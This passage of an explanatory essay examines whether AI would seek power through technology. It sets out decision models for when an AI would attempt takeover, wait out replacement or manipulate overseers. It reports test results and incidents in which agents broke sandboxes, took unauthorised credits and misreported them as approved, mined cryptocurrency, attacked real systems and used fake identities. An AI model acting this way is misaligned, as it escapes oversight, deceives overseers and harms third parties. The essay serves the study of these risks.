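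An all-purpose technology might come close to the second kind. Cheaper energy or faster computers could raise an agent's chances of getting whatever it wanted, so it would accept at least a small risk to get them. But Tarsney thinks real choices will rarely fit the first two definitions, because most actions close off some possibilities while opening others.

No definition of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what agents with unknown goals would choose. Tarsney proves this with a choice that, for four possible outcomes, works as follows. One technology lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to a half and leaves the other three with a chance of a sixth each. Which is better depends on the agent:

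| Agent | Ruling out one outcome | Favouring one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: values one outcome at 1 and three at 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that dislikes only one outcome would want technology that prevents it, while an agent that likes only one outcome would want technology that helps achieve it. Without knowing a random agent's goals, no one could say which technology it would be more likely to choose.

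That problem largely disappears for an agent that has a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. In Tarsney's model, such power is worth close to the maximum to every agent, whatever its preferences. Most agents would find it tempting unless they expected to do very well without it or seeking it had very serious downsides. The thesis has much less predictive power in a world of many strong competitors, where a bid for power is risky and could lose the agent other things it wants.

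The dispute over whether an AI would seek technology at humanity's expense therefore depends partly on how much power a technical lead could give it. The AI's unknown goal would matter less for predicting its behavior if the lead could bring a decisive strategic advantage, and much more if it brought only an advantage like the early American nuclear monopoly.

Gaining power need not mean taking it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any one of them could choose the toppings. Each has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody has lost any. Gaining power is at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't give way, and an AI and the people overseeing it might well behave like this. Tarsney doesn't argue that real AIs will have random goals, and accepts that training might make them predictably reluctant to seek power.

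### How technology can change the decision

An AI's chance of success connects its means to its motive. An inequality can express Shulman's comparison between cooperating and launching an attack that might fail. Neither the inequality nor its numbers come from these writers, and the numbers are invented for illustration. An AI attempts a takeover when

q × S + (1 − q) × F > C,

where q is its chance of success, S the value of success, F the value of failure and C the value of cooperation, all judged by its own goals.

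Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at S = 1, a failed one at F = 0 and not attempting one at C = 0.6. It then attempts a takeover only if q, its chance of success, is above 0.6. A technology that raised q from 0.1 to 0.5 would make the AI much more capable of taking over without giving it a reason to try. A smaller improvement, from 0.55 to 0.65, would change its decision. People who watched only its behaviour would see no warning until q passed 0.6, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn.

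Setting S at 1 fits Tarsney's near-absolute power, which is worth almost the maximum to any agent. C varies much more from goal to goal. An AI that is easy to please might get 0.95 from cooperating, and would then rebel only if its chance of success were above 95 per cent. One that gets only 0.1 from cooperating would rebel if its chance were above 10 per cent.

Technology can alter the other terms as well. The general threshold is

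q > (C − F) / (S − F).

If the AI could hide copies of itself so well that a failed attempt still left it with a payoff of 0.5, the threshold would fall from 0.6 to 0.2 because it would have less to lose, even with no better weapons. But inventions shared with people might make cooperation more rewarding. If a breakthrough raised the AI's chance of success, q, from 0.5 to 0.7 but also raised the payoff from cooperation, C, from 0.6 to 0.8, the AI would still cooperate.

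A patient AI might wait even after passing the threshold. Suppose that q is 0.65 today and that another year of research would raise it to 0.9, but people may replace the AI in the meantime and leave it with nothing. If the chance of replacement is 20 per cent, waiting is worth 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, more than the 0.65 from attacking now. If the chance is 30 per cent, waiting is worth only 0.63, so attacking now is better for the AI. Replacing models often would therefore give a hostile AI less time to prepare, but it would also give it more reason to attack early.

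The inequality leaves out any objection the AI might have to takeover itself. Thorstad's honest citizen wouldn't rob the bank even if success were certain (q = 1). If the AI's dislike of taking over subtracted 0.5 from the left-hand side, certain success would be worth only 0.5, and the AI would choose cooperation, which is worth 0.6. Tarsney points out that someone who knows nothing about an AI's values has no more reason to expect such a dislike than a liking for power. Developers aren't in that position, since they choose how to train the AI.

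### Human override as a standing cost

The arguments from option-counting and random desires need assumptions about which goals are likely. Clark tries to do without them. As long as people are able to stop an AI or change its goal, Clark argues, the possibility that they will do so is a cost to almost any lasting goal, whatever that goal is. If X is what the AI would expect to achieve without interference, v the chance of an override and L the expected loss if one happens, the AI can expect to achieve

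X − v × L.

Suppose that an outcome is worth X = 100 to an AI if humans don't override it, the chance of an override is v = 10 per cent, and an override would reduce that value by L = 60. The AI can expect 94, so the possibility of an override lowers its expected value by 6. This gives it a reason to prefer a world in which people are less likely to intervene, even if it doesn't dislike them.

Clark admits that the claim is "nearly analytic", meaning that it almost follows from its conditions. One condition is that the goal takes time and needs the AI to keep running, so the argument hardly applies to short tasks. If there is a 1 per cent chance of an override each month, a one-day errand has about a 0.03 per cent chance of being interrupted, while a ten-year project has about a 70 per cent chance.

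The goal must also be something other than human welfare, and the comparison must keep everything else equal, including the electricity, hardware and repairs that people provide.

The most doubtful condition is that the AI treats its goal as "settled". Clark uses this to mean that it sees no value in being corrected, either as evidence about what its goal should be or as a way to catch its own mistakes. Suppose instead that half of all overrides would lose the AI 60 units of value and the other half would prevent errors that would lose it 80. The average override would then gain it 10, and it would want people to keep the power to intervene. Clark accepts that the prevalence of settled goals in practice is disputed. An AI unsure of its objective could have good reason to defer to people if they were reasonably rational and it judged its own uncertainty well.

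Where the conditions do hold, the argument gives the direction of the incentive but not its strength. Clark compares four responses: the AI could put up with the risk, make itself indispensable, influence people so that they intervene less, or remove their ability to intervene. Putting up with the risk requires nothing extra of the AI and provokes nobody. Each of the other three has drawbacks and might provoke the intervention it was meant to prevent.

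Removing people looks like a poor choice while the AI needs them. Suppose it hopes to achieve 100 units of its goal, of which 30 depend on people's supplies and labour, and it expects to lose 6 to the risk of leaving people in place. Even a takeover that was certain to succeed and used no resources would leave it with 70, against 94 for tolerating the risk. If robot industry could replace nearly everything people provide, so that removing them lost only 2, success would leave it with 98. But if the attempt itself used up 0.5 and failure left the AI with nothing, it would still need a better than 96 per cent chance of success. In this example, removing people is worthwhile only if technology makes them almost unnecessary and victory almost certain.

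Quiet influence can pay much sooner. Say that a campaign costs 1 and has a 50 per cent chance of recovering 4 of the 6 points. It also has a 1 per cent chance of provoking an intervention that costs 80. Its net value is

0.5 × 4 − 1 − 0.01 × (80 − 6) = 0.26.

The campaign is barely worthwhile, and it would lose 6.4 if the chance of provoking people were 10 per cent. Clark sees a similar pattern in human institutions. Firms almost never try to overthrow the governments that regulate them, but they often lobby those governments or become too important to close.

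An AI that truly wanted people to flourish would have no reason to wipe them out, but Clark argues that it might still manipulate its overseers. If some 20,000 people oversee the leading AI systems on behalf of 8.1 billion, only about one person in 400,000 is an overseer. If the AI's goal were simply to maximize the sum of everyone's welfare, manipulating the overseers would reduce that sum very little, even if it destroyed all their welfare. The argument fails if living under accountable government is part of everyone's welfare, because manipulating the overseers would then harm everyone. Clark accepts this, but doubts that training would reliably preserve such a value.

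An AI can also make overrides less likely by being honest and reliable, so wanting fewer overrides is not in itself a sign of danger. An AI that had earned people's trust this way would have little to gain from manipulation. If the chance of an override fell from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the expected loss would fall from 6 to 0.6, which is less than the AI would give up to run the influence campaign.

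## What tests of current AI systems show about their goals

Researchers can't tell from theory which goals training has given a particular AI. They have therefore set AI models tasks in which avoiding shutdown or taking extra resources would help, and counted how often the models do either without being asked.

An agent might break a rule to finish a task, acquire money or computing power that the task requires, or develop technology to gain power that outlasts the task. Only the last would come close to the behavior described in the takeover argument. The first two matter because they involve the same kind of reasoning about how to reach a goal.

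### What models write about instrumental goals

In *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), Yufei He and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Their test, InstrumentalEval, has 76 written scenarios about evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to share people's aims, and deception. The model only writes an answer, and a second model judges whether the answer contains instrumental reasoning.

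Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, gave the test to 16 versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small open model, saved at different points in its training. Its reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers to problems a computer can check, such as mathematics and coding. GPT-4o scored each test answer from 0 to 1, and answers scoring at least 0.5 counted as instrumental.

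| Stage of training | Answers counted as instrumental |
|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 25.0% |
| After learning which answers people prefer | 38.2% |
| 200 steps into reinforcement learning | 46.1% |
| 800 steps in | 22.4% |
| Final version | 11.8% |

Between the first row and the last, 13 scenarios stopped producing instrumental answers and three started. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2 per cent of the time, so the overall fall is probably real. The peak is much less certain, because a second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on only 55 per cent of the answers at step 200, compared with the 46 to 54 per cent expected if it had assigned its labels at random.

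This is some evidence that more reward for results doesn't always lead to more instrumental goals. But solving a mathematics problem doesn't require much money or protection from shutdown, so other kinds of reinforcement learning might have a different effect.

Instructions can change the answers far more than this training did. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) added one of two short endings to each InstrumentalEval prompt. The first told the model to prioritize completing its objective without interruption and to keep control of the resources it needed. The second forbade deception, resisting shutdown and similar behaviour. The larger of two instruction-following Qwen3 models gave instrumental answers 81.69 per cent of the time with the first ending and 2.82 per cent with the second, partly because it refused more tasks with the second.

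Larger models were no harder to steer. With the restrictive ending, the smaller instruction-following model scored 4.23 per cent, only about one answer more than the larger one. Every version of the experiment included an added ending, so the results show how easily people can push these models in either direction but give little evidence of what the models do without one.

### When the permitted route is blocked

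In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested what AI agents do when they can run commands and change files, rather than what they say about resisting shutdown. They gave ten models seven office-like tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, the agent had to keep a cloud service running despite a budget shortfall, and could take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In others, it could submit a job through an account it wasn't supposed to use, or disable the controls that were about to shut its computer down.

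A program checked what the agent had changed, and the researchers reviewed the records of doubtful cases. They counted the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Each task came in eight versions, with 210 runs of each version across all tasks and models. The counts below are calculated from the totals and differences the researchers report.

| Version of the task | Runs with the shortcut | Rate |
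|---|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 | 1.9% |
| The same, with monitoring | 6 | 2.9% |
| The same, with critical stakes | 4 | 1.9% |
| Critical stakes described in existential terms | 3 | 1.4% |
| Rules about the shortcut vague | 14 | 6.7% |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 | 17.6% |

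The overall rate includes 18 runs in which the shortcut was allowed, as well as rule-breaking. When the rules clearly forbade the shortcut and the official route worked, agents took the shortcut in only 17 of 840 runs (2 per cent). They took it most often when they couldn't finish without it and hardly ever when it was useless, which fits Bostrom's account of instrumental goals. Telling the agents that the task was critical made no difference.

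Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro took the shortcut in about 17 per cent of their runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. When the official route to more cloud credits was blocked, GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits from another team and wrote that finance would sort out the transfer later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

In 83 of the 86 cases, the agent appeared from the record to be taking a shortcut to complete its task, and in 74 of those it had tried the official procedure first. Some agents then gave misleading accounts of what they had done, for example by calling an unauthorised transfer approved. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no coherent planning against users' interests.

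Training can reward a shortcut directly. According to *CheatBench* (2026), a paper from the Center for AI Safety, Anthropic rolled back one training run after agents learned to write for reviewers their instructions had never mentioned. The agents had also learned to add excessive disclaimers because these earned a reward meant for honesty. A model can pick up such habits without any wider aim.

### Resources nobody offered

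The clearest case of an agent acquiring resources that its task didn't need comes from the Chinese company Alibaba. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how developers there trained an agent called ROME by reinforcement learning. When a firewall reported suspicious traffic from the training servers, the developers first suspected an intruder or a faulty setting, but the traffic coincided with periods when the agent was running code. ROME had used some of the processors meant for its training to mine cryptocurrency, and had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer.

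ROME took both actions without being prompted to, and neither was necessary for its assigned tasks. The behaviour arose during reinforcement learning, and the developers call it an instrumental side effect, but they identify no reward for the mining itself. Money and computing power would help with many goals, but the developers do not identify a goal that the money would have served. ROME may have been repeating a pattern of commands from its training data, which drew on about a million public code repositories.

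Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had a much more obvious purpose when it broke into real systems during a hacking exercise. It was instructed to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target and told that it had no internet access, but a setup error had left it connected. Anthropic reports that the model decided to publish harmful software on a public site. It needed an email address to create an account there, so it looked for payment accounts and cryptocurrency to buy a phone number that would let it register one. It eventually found a free email service. Fifteen systems installed the software, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

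Each step served the one before it, much as self-protection served Omohundro's chess robot. The instructions called for an attack on a simulated target only, but did not specify which systems were off limits. Anthropic could not find a single cause in the model's training, but it found that Mythos 5 repeatedly interpreted strong evidence that it was on the real internet as evidence of a simulation, which made continuing easier to justify.

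Anthropic had identified three other incidents in which Claude models attacked real systems during such exercises. It then searched about 481 million records for similar behaviour and found no further cases as serious. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

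Mythos 5 behaved similarly in a test by the AI Security Institute (AISI), which had deliberately allowed internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions outside the scope of the exercise in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs. One agent created fake identities to persuade a real person to accept harmful code, and another left accounts and files online that later agents found and reused.

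Nobody had told the agents either to deceive people or not to. In some runs, a faulty prompt led them to believe that they could not finish within the intended limits, but agents sometimes went beyond those limits even when they had the instructions needed to finish properly. AISI concluded that the agents were trying to complete the assigned task.

### The Mythos sandbox tests

Anthropic has since built a test of whether its models leave a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks an agent can reach. O'Rahilly and Kaviani deliberately weakened the sandboxes and placed something useful outside, as they explain in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (2026). The tasks are routine computer work. There are over 1,700 scenarios, according to *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese site DoNews. Some prompts urge the model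 to hurry or search widely, but none tells it to leave the sandbox or gives it permission to use what is outside.

In Anthropic's November 2026 tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 used files or login details from outside a weakened sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). The Siren results also include a separate rate for use that the model had no reasonable basis for thinking was allowed. 杨 puts this rate at 25.8 per cent for Mythos 5 and 12.7 per cent for Mythos 5.1, but only 0.6 to 1.6 per cent for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models.

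The newest models still reached outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21 to 32 per cent of scenarios. They seem to have improved more at leaving alone what they find than at staying inside. Attempts to reach outside fell by 68 to 96 per cent when the prompt described the sandbox and its limits and told the model to stop and report if it lacked permission. For the newest models, they fell to about 2 per cent or less.

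A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so a low rate of bad behaviour may partly reflect its suspicion. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses a separate set of Anthropic's audits. A review of the model's internal activity linked a belief that it was being tested to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts, compared with 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little idea of whether this belief improved the model's behaviour or by how much.

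According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise tests. Believing it is in a test could also make a model behave worse than it would elsewhere, because it may think nobody can get hurt. Mythos 5 excused attacks on real systems by calling them simulated. The fall from 39 to 3.1 per cent is large enough to suggest a real change in behaviour under these conditions, but it doesn't show that the danger outside them fell 13-fold.

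### Shortcuts, resources and lasting power

Agents have taken shortcuts in many tests, and several have acquired accounts, login details or computing power without permission. None of these agents developed new technology to gain lasting power. The accounts one AISI agent left for others outlasted its run, but they were for solving the same exercise.

A sceptic can point out that in nearly all of these cases the models were only trying to complete the assigned task. Anthropic found no goals beyond the exercise in the incidents it examined. When it monitored Mythos 5.1 inside the company, it found the model evading restrictions or launching helpers without the usual permission checks in fewer than 0.01 per cent of completions, and it says those actions also served the user's task. On this view, the models are careless and too eager to finish, and developers can do a great deal about both problems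 with clearer rules, better training and properly built sandboxes.

On the worried reading of the same observation, an AI that pursues money, access and false identities because a task seems to need them is already doing what the theory of instrumental goals describes, and it doesn't need a secret final goal to do so. *AI Safety* (2026) adds that the written reasoning in many of the 2026 incidents suggests the agents sensed they were doing something wrong and found excuses for it. An AI with a more ambitious task and greater skill at invention might follow the same reasoning and develop technology that people couldn't easily take back.

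The sceptical reading fits today's results better, except perhaps for ROME's unexplained mining. But the results are weak evidence of what an AI would do with a long-term goal. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and an AI with such a short task has little use for power that lasts for years. The results also can't rule out a treacherous turn. A more informative experiment would give an agent a project lasting months and the chance to build a tool it would still control after the project ended.

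## How fast can AI reasoning become working technology?

An AI could develop some technologies much faster than others. It could write an algorithm and test it on the computer it was already running on, but someone would have to physically make a drug or a machine to see whether it worked. How quickly an AI could out-invent humanity therefore depends on how much of the technology it needs can be built and tested on a computer.

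### Inventions that need no laboratory

Bostrom's first example of better technology was a more efficient algorithm, which would let an AI think faster on its existing hardware. OpenAI's models found several such algorithms in the autumn of 2026. One computes the Fourier transform, which splits a signal, such as a sound, into its component frequencies. MRI scanners, audio software and mobile phones all use the transform.

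The obvious way to compute the Fourier transform of a signal with N samples takes about N² operations. In 1965, James Cooley and John Tukey published the fast Fourier transform (FFT), which takes about N log N. OpenAI published a very slightly better method on 6 October 2026 and a much better one on 24 November. The table omits constant factors and uses base-2 logarithms.

| Method | Operations for N samples | For a million samples |
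|---|---|---|
| Direct calculation | N² | 1 trillion |
| FFT, 1965 | N log N | 20 million |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | N (log N)^(1 − 10⁻¹³) | 20 million, less about six millionths of one operation |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | about N √(log N) | 4.5 million |

In *Faster Fourier Transform*, Cook (2026) called the October result amazing but of no practical value for now. Cook also wondered whether the tiny improvement on the old limit would grow, and it did after seven weeks.

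Even the November result changes little in practice. Maier (2026) explains in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* that a perfect implementation could save at most a factor of four or five on a million samples, ignoring constant factors. The theoretical model counts only weighted sums of two numbers and leaves out the time spent fetching data from memory, which dominates the running time of real programs. OpenAI also proved that no method in this model can do substantially better than its own. So on this measure nobody, however intelligent, can repeat the gain of the 1965 algorithm, which cut the work for a million samples 50,000-fold.

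An improved bound describes how the work grows as a problem gets bigger, but not the size at which the new method becomes faster than older ones. Integer multiplication shows how large that size can be. The school method multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other. Faster methods apply a Fourier transform to the digits of both numbers, multiply the results position by position, then transform back and carry. Harvey and van der Hoeven's *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)* achieved the speed in its title, which most experts thought was the best possible. But according to the blogger Henry (2025), the algorithm is worth using only for numbers above 2 to the power 1729¹². Writing down such a number at Feynman's density of 100 atoms per bit would take over a trillion tonnes of carbon.

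In October, OpenAI's models found an algorithm with complexity slightly below n log n. *What AI math is like* (Vitalik, 2026) calls this algorithm "galactic" too, meaning that its constant factors are too large for it to help at any practical size. Vitalik thinks most of the algorithms AI has recently found are galactic.

Faster matrix multiplication would matter more to an AI, because running a neural network consists largely of multiplying matrices. The textbook method takes about n³ operations to multiply two n-by-n matrices. OpenAI's October algorithm lowered the exponent to 9/4, and *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes the November proof that it can go no lower. If the two methods had equal constant factors, the new one would need a thousandth as many operations when n is 10,000. If its constant were a million times larger,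 it would need fewer operations only when n exceeded 100 million.

An algorithm that broke widely used encryption could be far more useful to an AI seeking control, since it might give the AI access to other people's computers and bank accounts without any new machinery. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) is virtually certain that AI companies have unpublished results of this kind, though he is much less confident in the rumours about their details. AI has already found an attack on lattice problems, which some newer encryption relies on, but the attack runs only on a quantum computer, which someone would still have to build.

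Mathematics also gives an AI unusually quick feedback. OpenAI wrote its main November results on the Fourier transform in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. Within a day, a blogger had rebuilt the formal proof on a home computer, which took about four hours. An AI that gets feedback this fast can fail many times in a week and still finish a proof.

### Designs that somebody has to test

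Feedback is slower in biology. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. For one target protein, the model first proposed how the new protein might fit against it, then wrote and ran programs to explore shapes and amino acids that would support that fit.

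GPT-6.2 designed the structures of small proteins meant to bind to five target proteins. Specialised biology models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and selected which candidates to make, and the company Onava tested 322 of them. Of these, 35 (10.9 per cent) bound to their targets, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported 19 per cent, but only some of its targets were the same.

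Results varied widely by target. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) lists 18 successes for one target and one for another. If Onava tested about 64 designs for each, the success rates were 28 and 1.6 per cent. At those rates, a researcher would need to test about seven designs for the easier target and about 150 for the harder one to have a 90 per cent chance of at least one success.

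A low success rate mainly adds expense when tests can run at the same time, because a laboratory can test 150 proteins in about the time it takes to test seven. But when each test has to wait for the result of the last, repeated failures add years.

Small changes to designs that already worked succeeded much more often. In another experiment, OpenAI's models redesigned the parts of six small antibodies that bind to a target, and 128 of the 182 new sequences (70 per cent) still bound. An AI that improves existing technology therefore needs fewer trials than one that invents something with no working predecessor.

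Binding is also only the beginning. A medicine has to be stable, act on the right target and not harm the patient, and these tests mostly follow one another, since nobody should inject a protein into people before checking that it is stable. If p is the share of a project's time that goes on tests nobody can shorten, faster thinking can speed the project up by at most

1 / p.

If testing takes half of a project's time, as in the earlier example of 50 weeks of thought and 50 of experiments, even infinitely fast thinking only doubles the speed. If testing takes a tenth, the limit is a tenfold speedup. An AI could finish in one year a project that would take people 50 years only if the unavoidable tests took no more than 2 per cent of that time.

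Simulation can reduce p, but only where people know enough to write a trustworthy one. Aircraft designers can test wings on a computer because they have decades of wind-tunnel measurements to check the program against. AI predicts the shapes of many natural proteins well because it learned from a large public archive of structures that laboratories had measured over several decades.

A simulation is much less useful when nobody has made the relevant measurements. On a computer test of designing proteins around a required feature, OpenAI's best internal model succeeded 43.7 per cent of the time and RFdiffusion 27.8 per cent. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences*, about an earlier protein model, warns that such tests are often of limited value because it is unclear whether better scores make a model more useful in the real world. The 43.7 per cent score is therefore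 a reason to make more proteins, but researchers still have to make them to find out whether they work.

### Drexler's machines

Molecular nanotechnology is the hardest test of the claim that AI could invent technology rapidly, because it would be enormously powerful and nobody has built it. Eric Drexler set out the proposal in his 1992 book *Nanosystems*. Chemists usually make a substance by mixing molecules and letting them collide. Drexler proposed "mechanosynthesis", in which a tiny machine holds a reactive group of atoms at the tip of a tool and presses it against the exact spot where it should bond. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes one of the designs from this work, a set of gears made of about 3,500 atoms, roughly a third as many as in a molecule of haemoglobin.

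Such machines could work with materials like diamond. Proteins are much weaker because the forces that hold them in their folded shapes are at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond or iron. On Drexler's cautious figures, a tiny factory could copy itself in an hour. If the first one weighed 10⁻¹⁵ kilograms, about as much as a bacterium, 60 doublings would produce more than a tonne of them in two and a half days. Nearly all the uncertainty about timing is therefore about how long it would take to build the first working machine.

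Yudkowsky and Soares think that an AI with a lead of only months could use such technology to destroy every competitor, human or machine. A single invention would then give the AI a decisive strategic advantage, which nuclear weapons did not give the United States during its early monopoly.

Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, argued in 2001 that such machines were impossible. He had two main objections. A chemical reaction involves a dozen or so atoms moving together in a very small space, so a machine would need many "fingers" to control them all, and fingers made of atoms would be too fat to fit. The fingers would also be too sticky, because an atom that bonded to one might not detach.

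Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. Like enzymes, his tools would bring a single reactive molecule to a specific place, where it would react through ordinary chemistry. In a published exchange in 2003, Smalley answered that enzymes need water, and that life in water cannot make steel or a silicon crystal. Drexler said his machines would not be enzymes and would not need water.

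An experiment from the same year weakens Smalley's first two objections. Using only mechanical force, researchers in Japan pulled a chosen silicon atom off a surface with the tip of a microscope and put another into a gap. The tip was neither too fat to pick out one atom nor too sticky to release one. But moving single atoms on a prepared surface is still far from building a machine that places millions of them correctly and copies itself.

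### Biology as a working example

Yudkowsky and Soares answer doubts about feasibility by pointing to living cells, which show that microscopic machines can copy themselves. Algae are solar-powered factories a few thousandths of a millimetre wide that can double in number in less than a day. Inside them, ribosomes assemble whatever protein their instructions describe. The protein kinesin carries cargo along fibres inside cells, walking at up to 200 steps a second.

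Cells also make strong materials that are not protein. Ribosomes make the enzymes that help produce bone and wood. This suggests that an AI could build Drexler's machines by starting with biology. It could design proteins that build slightly stiffer tools, use those to build stiffer tools still, and eventually place individual atoms.

The comparison with living things supports self-copying machines in general more strongly than it supports Drexler's kind. No known organism assembles diamond machinery atom by atom, which is the part of the proposal that would outperform life most. On the route through proteins, each generation of tools also has to work before anyone can build the next, so tests can run in parallel only within a generation. GPT-6.2's successful proteins attach to a target, but a tool for building molecules would also have to hold a reactive group at the right angle, release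 it and be ready to do it again.

### The chemistry of placing atoms

An AI might avoid much of that work if it could simulate the chemistry accurately. Physicists have known the relevant equations since the 1920s, but solving them exactly becomes hopeless after a small number of electrons. One of the most trusted approximations takes an amount of computing that grows with the seventh power of the size of the system. Simulating ten times as many electrons therefore takes

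10⁷ = 10 million

times as long. Cheaper methods grow with the third power and would take only 1,000 times as long. Their errors, though, can be larger than the energy difference between the reaction an engineer wants and one that ruins the part. In their standard forms they also handle van der Waals forces badly, and these weak attractions between neighbouring molecules matter a great deal in very small machines.

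Surfaces cause another problem because their atoms move around. The top layers of a freshly cleaned silicon crystal rearrange themselves into a complicated pattern, which physicists first detected in 1959 but whose structure they worked out only in 1985, with the help of an electron microscope. A better theorist might have guessed the structure sooner, but would still have needed a measurement to know which guess was right.

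AI could well find better approximations. Researchers already train models to imitate slow chemical calculations in a small fraction of the time. AI also learned to predict protein shapes, a problem that once looked hopeless because trying every possible fold would take longer than the age of the universe. But it learned from an archive of measured proteins. No such archive exists for reactions at the tip of an atomic tool, so somebody would have to make at least some of the measurements.

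Carrying out the reactions demands great accuracy as well. Suppose that building the 3,500-atom gear takes one step per atom and that each step goes wrong once in 1,000 tries. The chance of making a perfect gear is

0.999³⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 3 per cent.

If a step went wrong only once in 100,000 tries, the chance would be about 97 per cent. A machine of a million atoms with that error rate would contain ten mistakes on average, so building it would require either better tools or a way to find and repair its faults.

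Yudkowsky and Soares think designing such technology is mainly a matter of thinking, and they "don't expect the experimentation and testing phase has to be all that long." They call this their best guess. Part of their earlier argument was that a superintelligence could leave generous margins for whatever it didn't know. Robert Freitas left such a margin in his 1998 design for an artificial red blood cell. He calculated that its diamond or corundum shell could hold gas at 100,000 atmospheres, but he limited the pressure to 1,000. At that pressure, the cell could still deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural cells.

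Safety margins work well for the strength of a wall but less well for a chemical reaction with several possible outcomes, because a designer can't leave room to avoid an outcome they don't know about. Some reactions may favor the right outcome so strongly that this doesn't matter, and a superintelligence could look for those. The number of tests it would need is unknown, but careful thought alone is unlikely to reduce it to zero.

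Yudkowsky and Soares expect humanity to lose even if they are wrong about nanotechnology. Their book's takeover story doesn't assume that an AI can build with atomic precision, and they argue that a superintelligence wouldn't need such an overwhelming advantage. This makes their wider case harder to refute, but the feasibility of nanotechnology is therefore only weak evidence for that case.

### Estimating the difficulty of an invention

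Forecasts of what AI will invent vary enormously. Ajeya Cotra, whose computing figures Karnofsky used, has suggested that "sci-fi technologies" such as molecular nanotechnology could arrive a year or two after a vast population of superhuman AI agents starts work. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) objects that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become and much less about how difficult particular technologies are. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, proposes to estimate that difficulty in three steps:

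1. Choose one technology and define it concretely, for example a probe that lands in another star system, copies itself from local materials and launches the copies onward.
2. State how many AI workers there are, how good and how fast they are, and what equipment they can control.
3. Estimate how long they would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

Epoch AI's proposed method resembles "exploratory engineering", in which people work out a plausible route to a technology that nobody can build yet. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky did this in 1903 when he showed that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did. Epoch AI admits that it chose successful examples and that the failures might look much worse. Its own method differs mainly in adding explicit assumptions about AI. Epoch AI knows of only one published attempt to use this method, Damon Binder's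 design for solar power built by robots.

Epoch AI argues that a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do is useful even if nobody can predict what it would do. If a billion AIs as good as the best human experts could build nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter ones surely could too. If the expert-level AIs failed, the smarter ones might still succeed, but the failure would at least show which extra abilities they would need.

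For nanotechnology, one of the most important unknowns is how many rounds of experiments must be done in sequence. The table assumes that the AI thinks instantly and has as many laboratories as it can use. The numbers of rounds are invented for illustration.

| Rounds of experiments in sequence | One day each | One week each | One month each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7 weeks | 1 year | 4 years |
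| 500 | 1.4 years | 10 years | 42 years |

Cotra's figure of a year or two fits the table if 50 week-long rounds are enough, or if automated laboratories can complete 500 rounds at one a day. It doesn't fit if making a new tool and cleaning a surface stretch each round to a month. It would be more productive to debate the number and length of these rounds, on which a chemist could offer evidence, than to debate how clever a superintelligence is.

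### AI as a researcher

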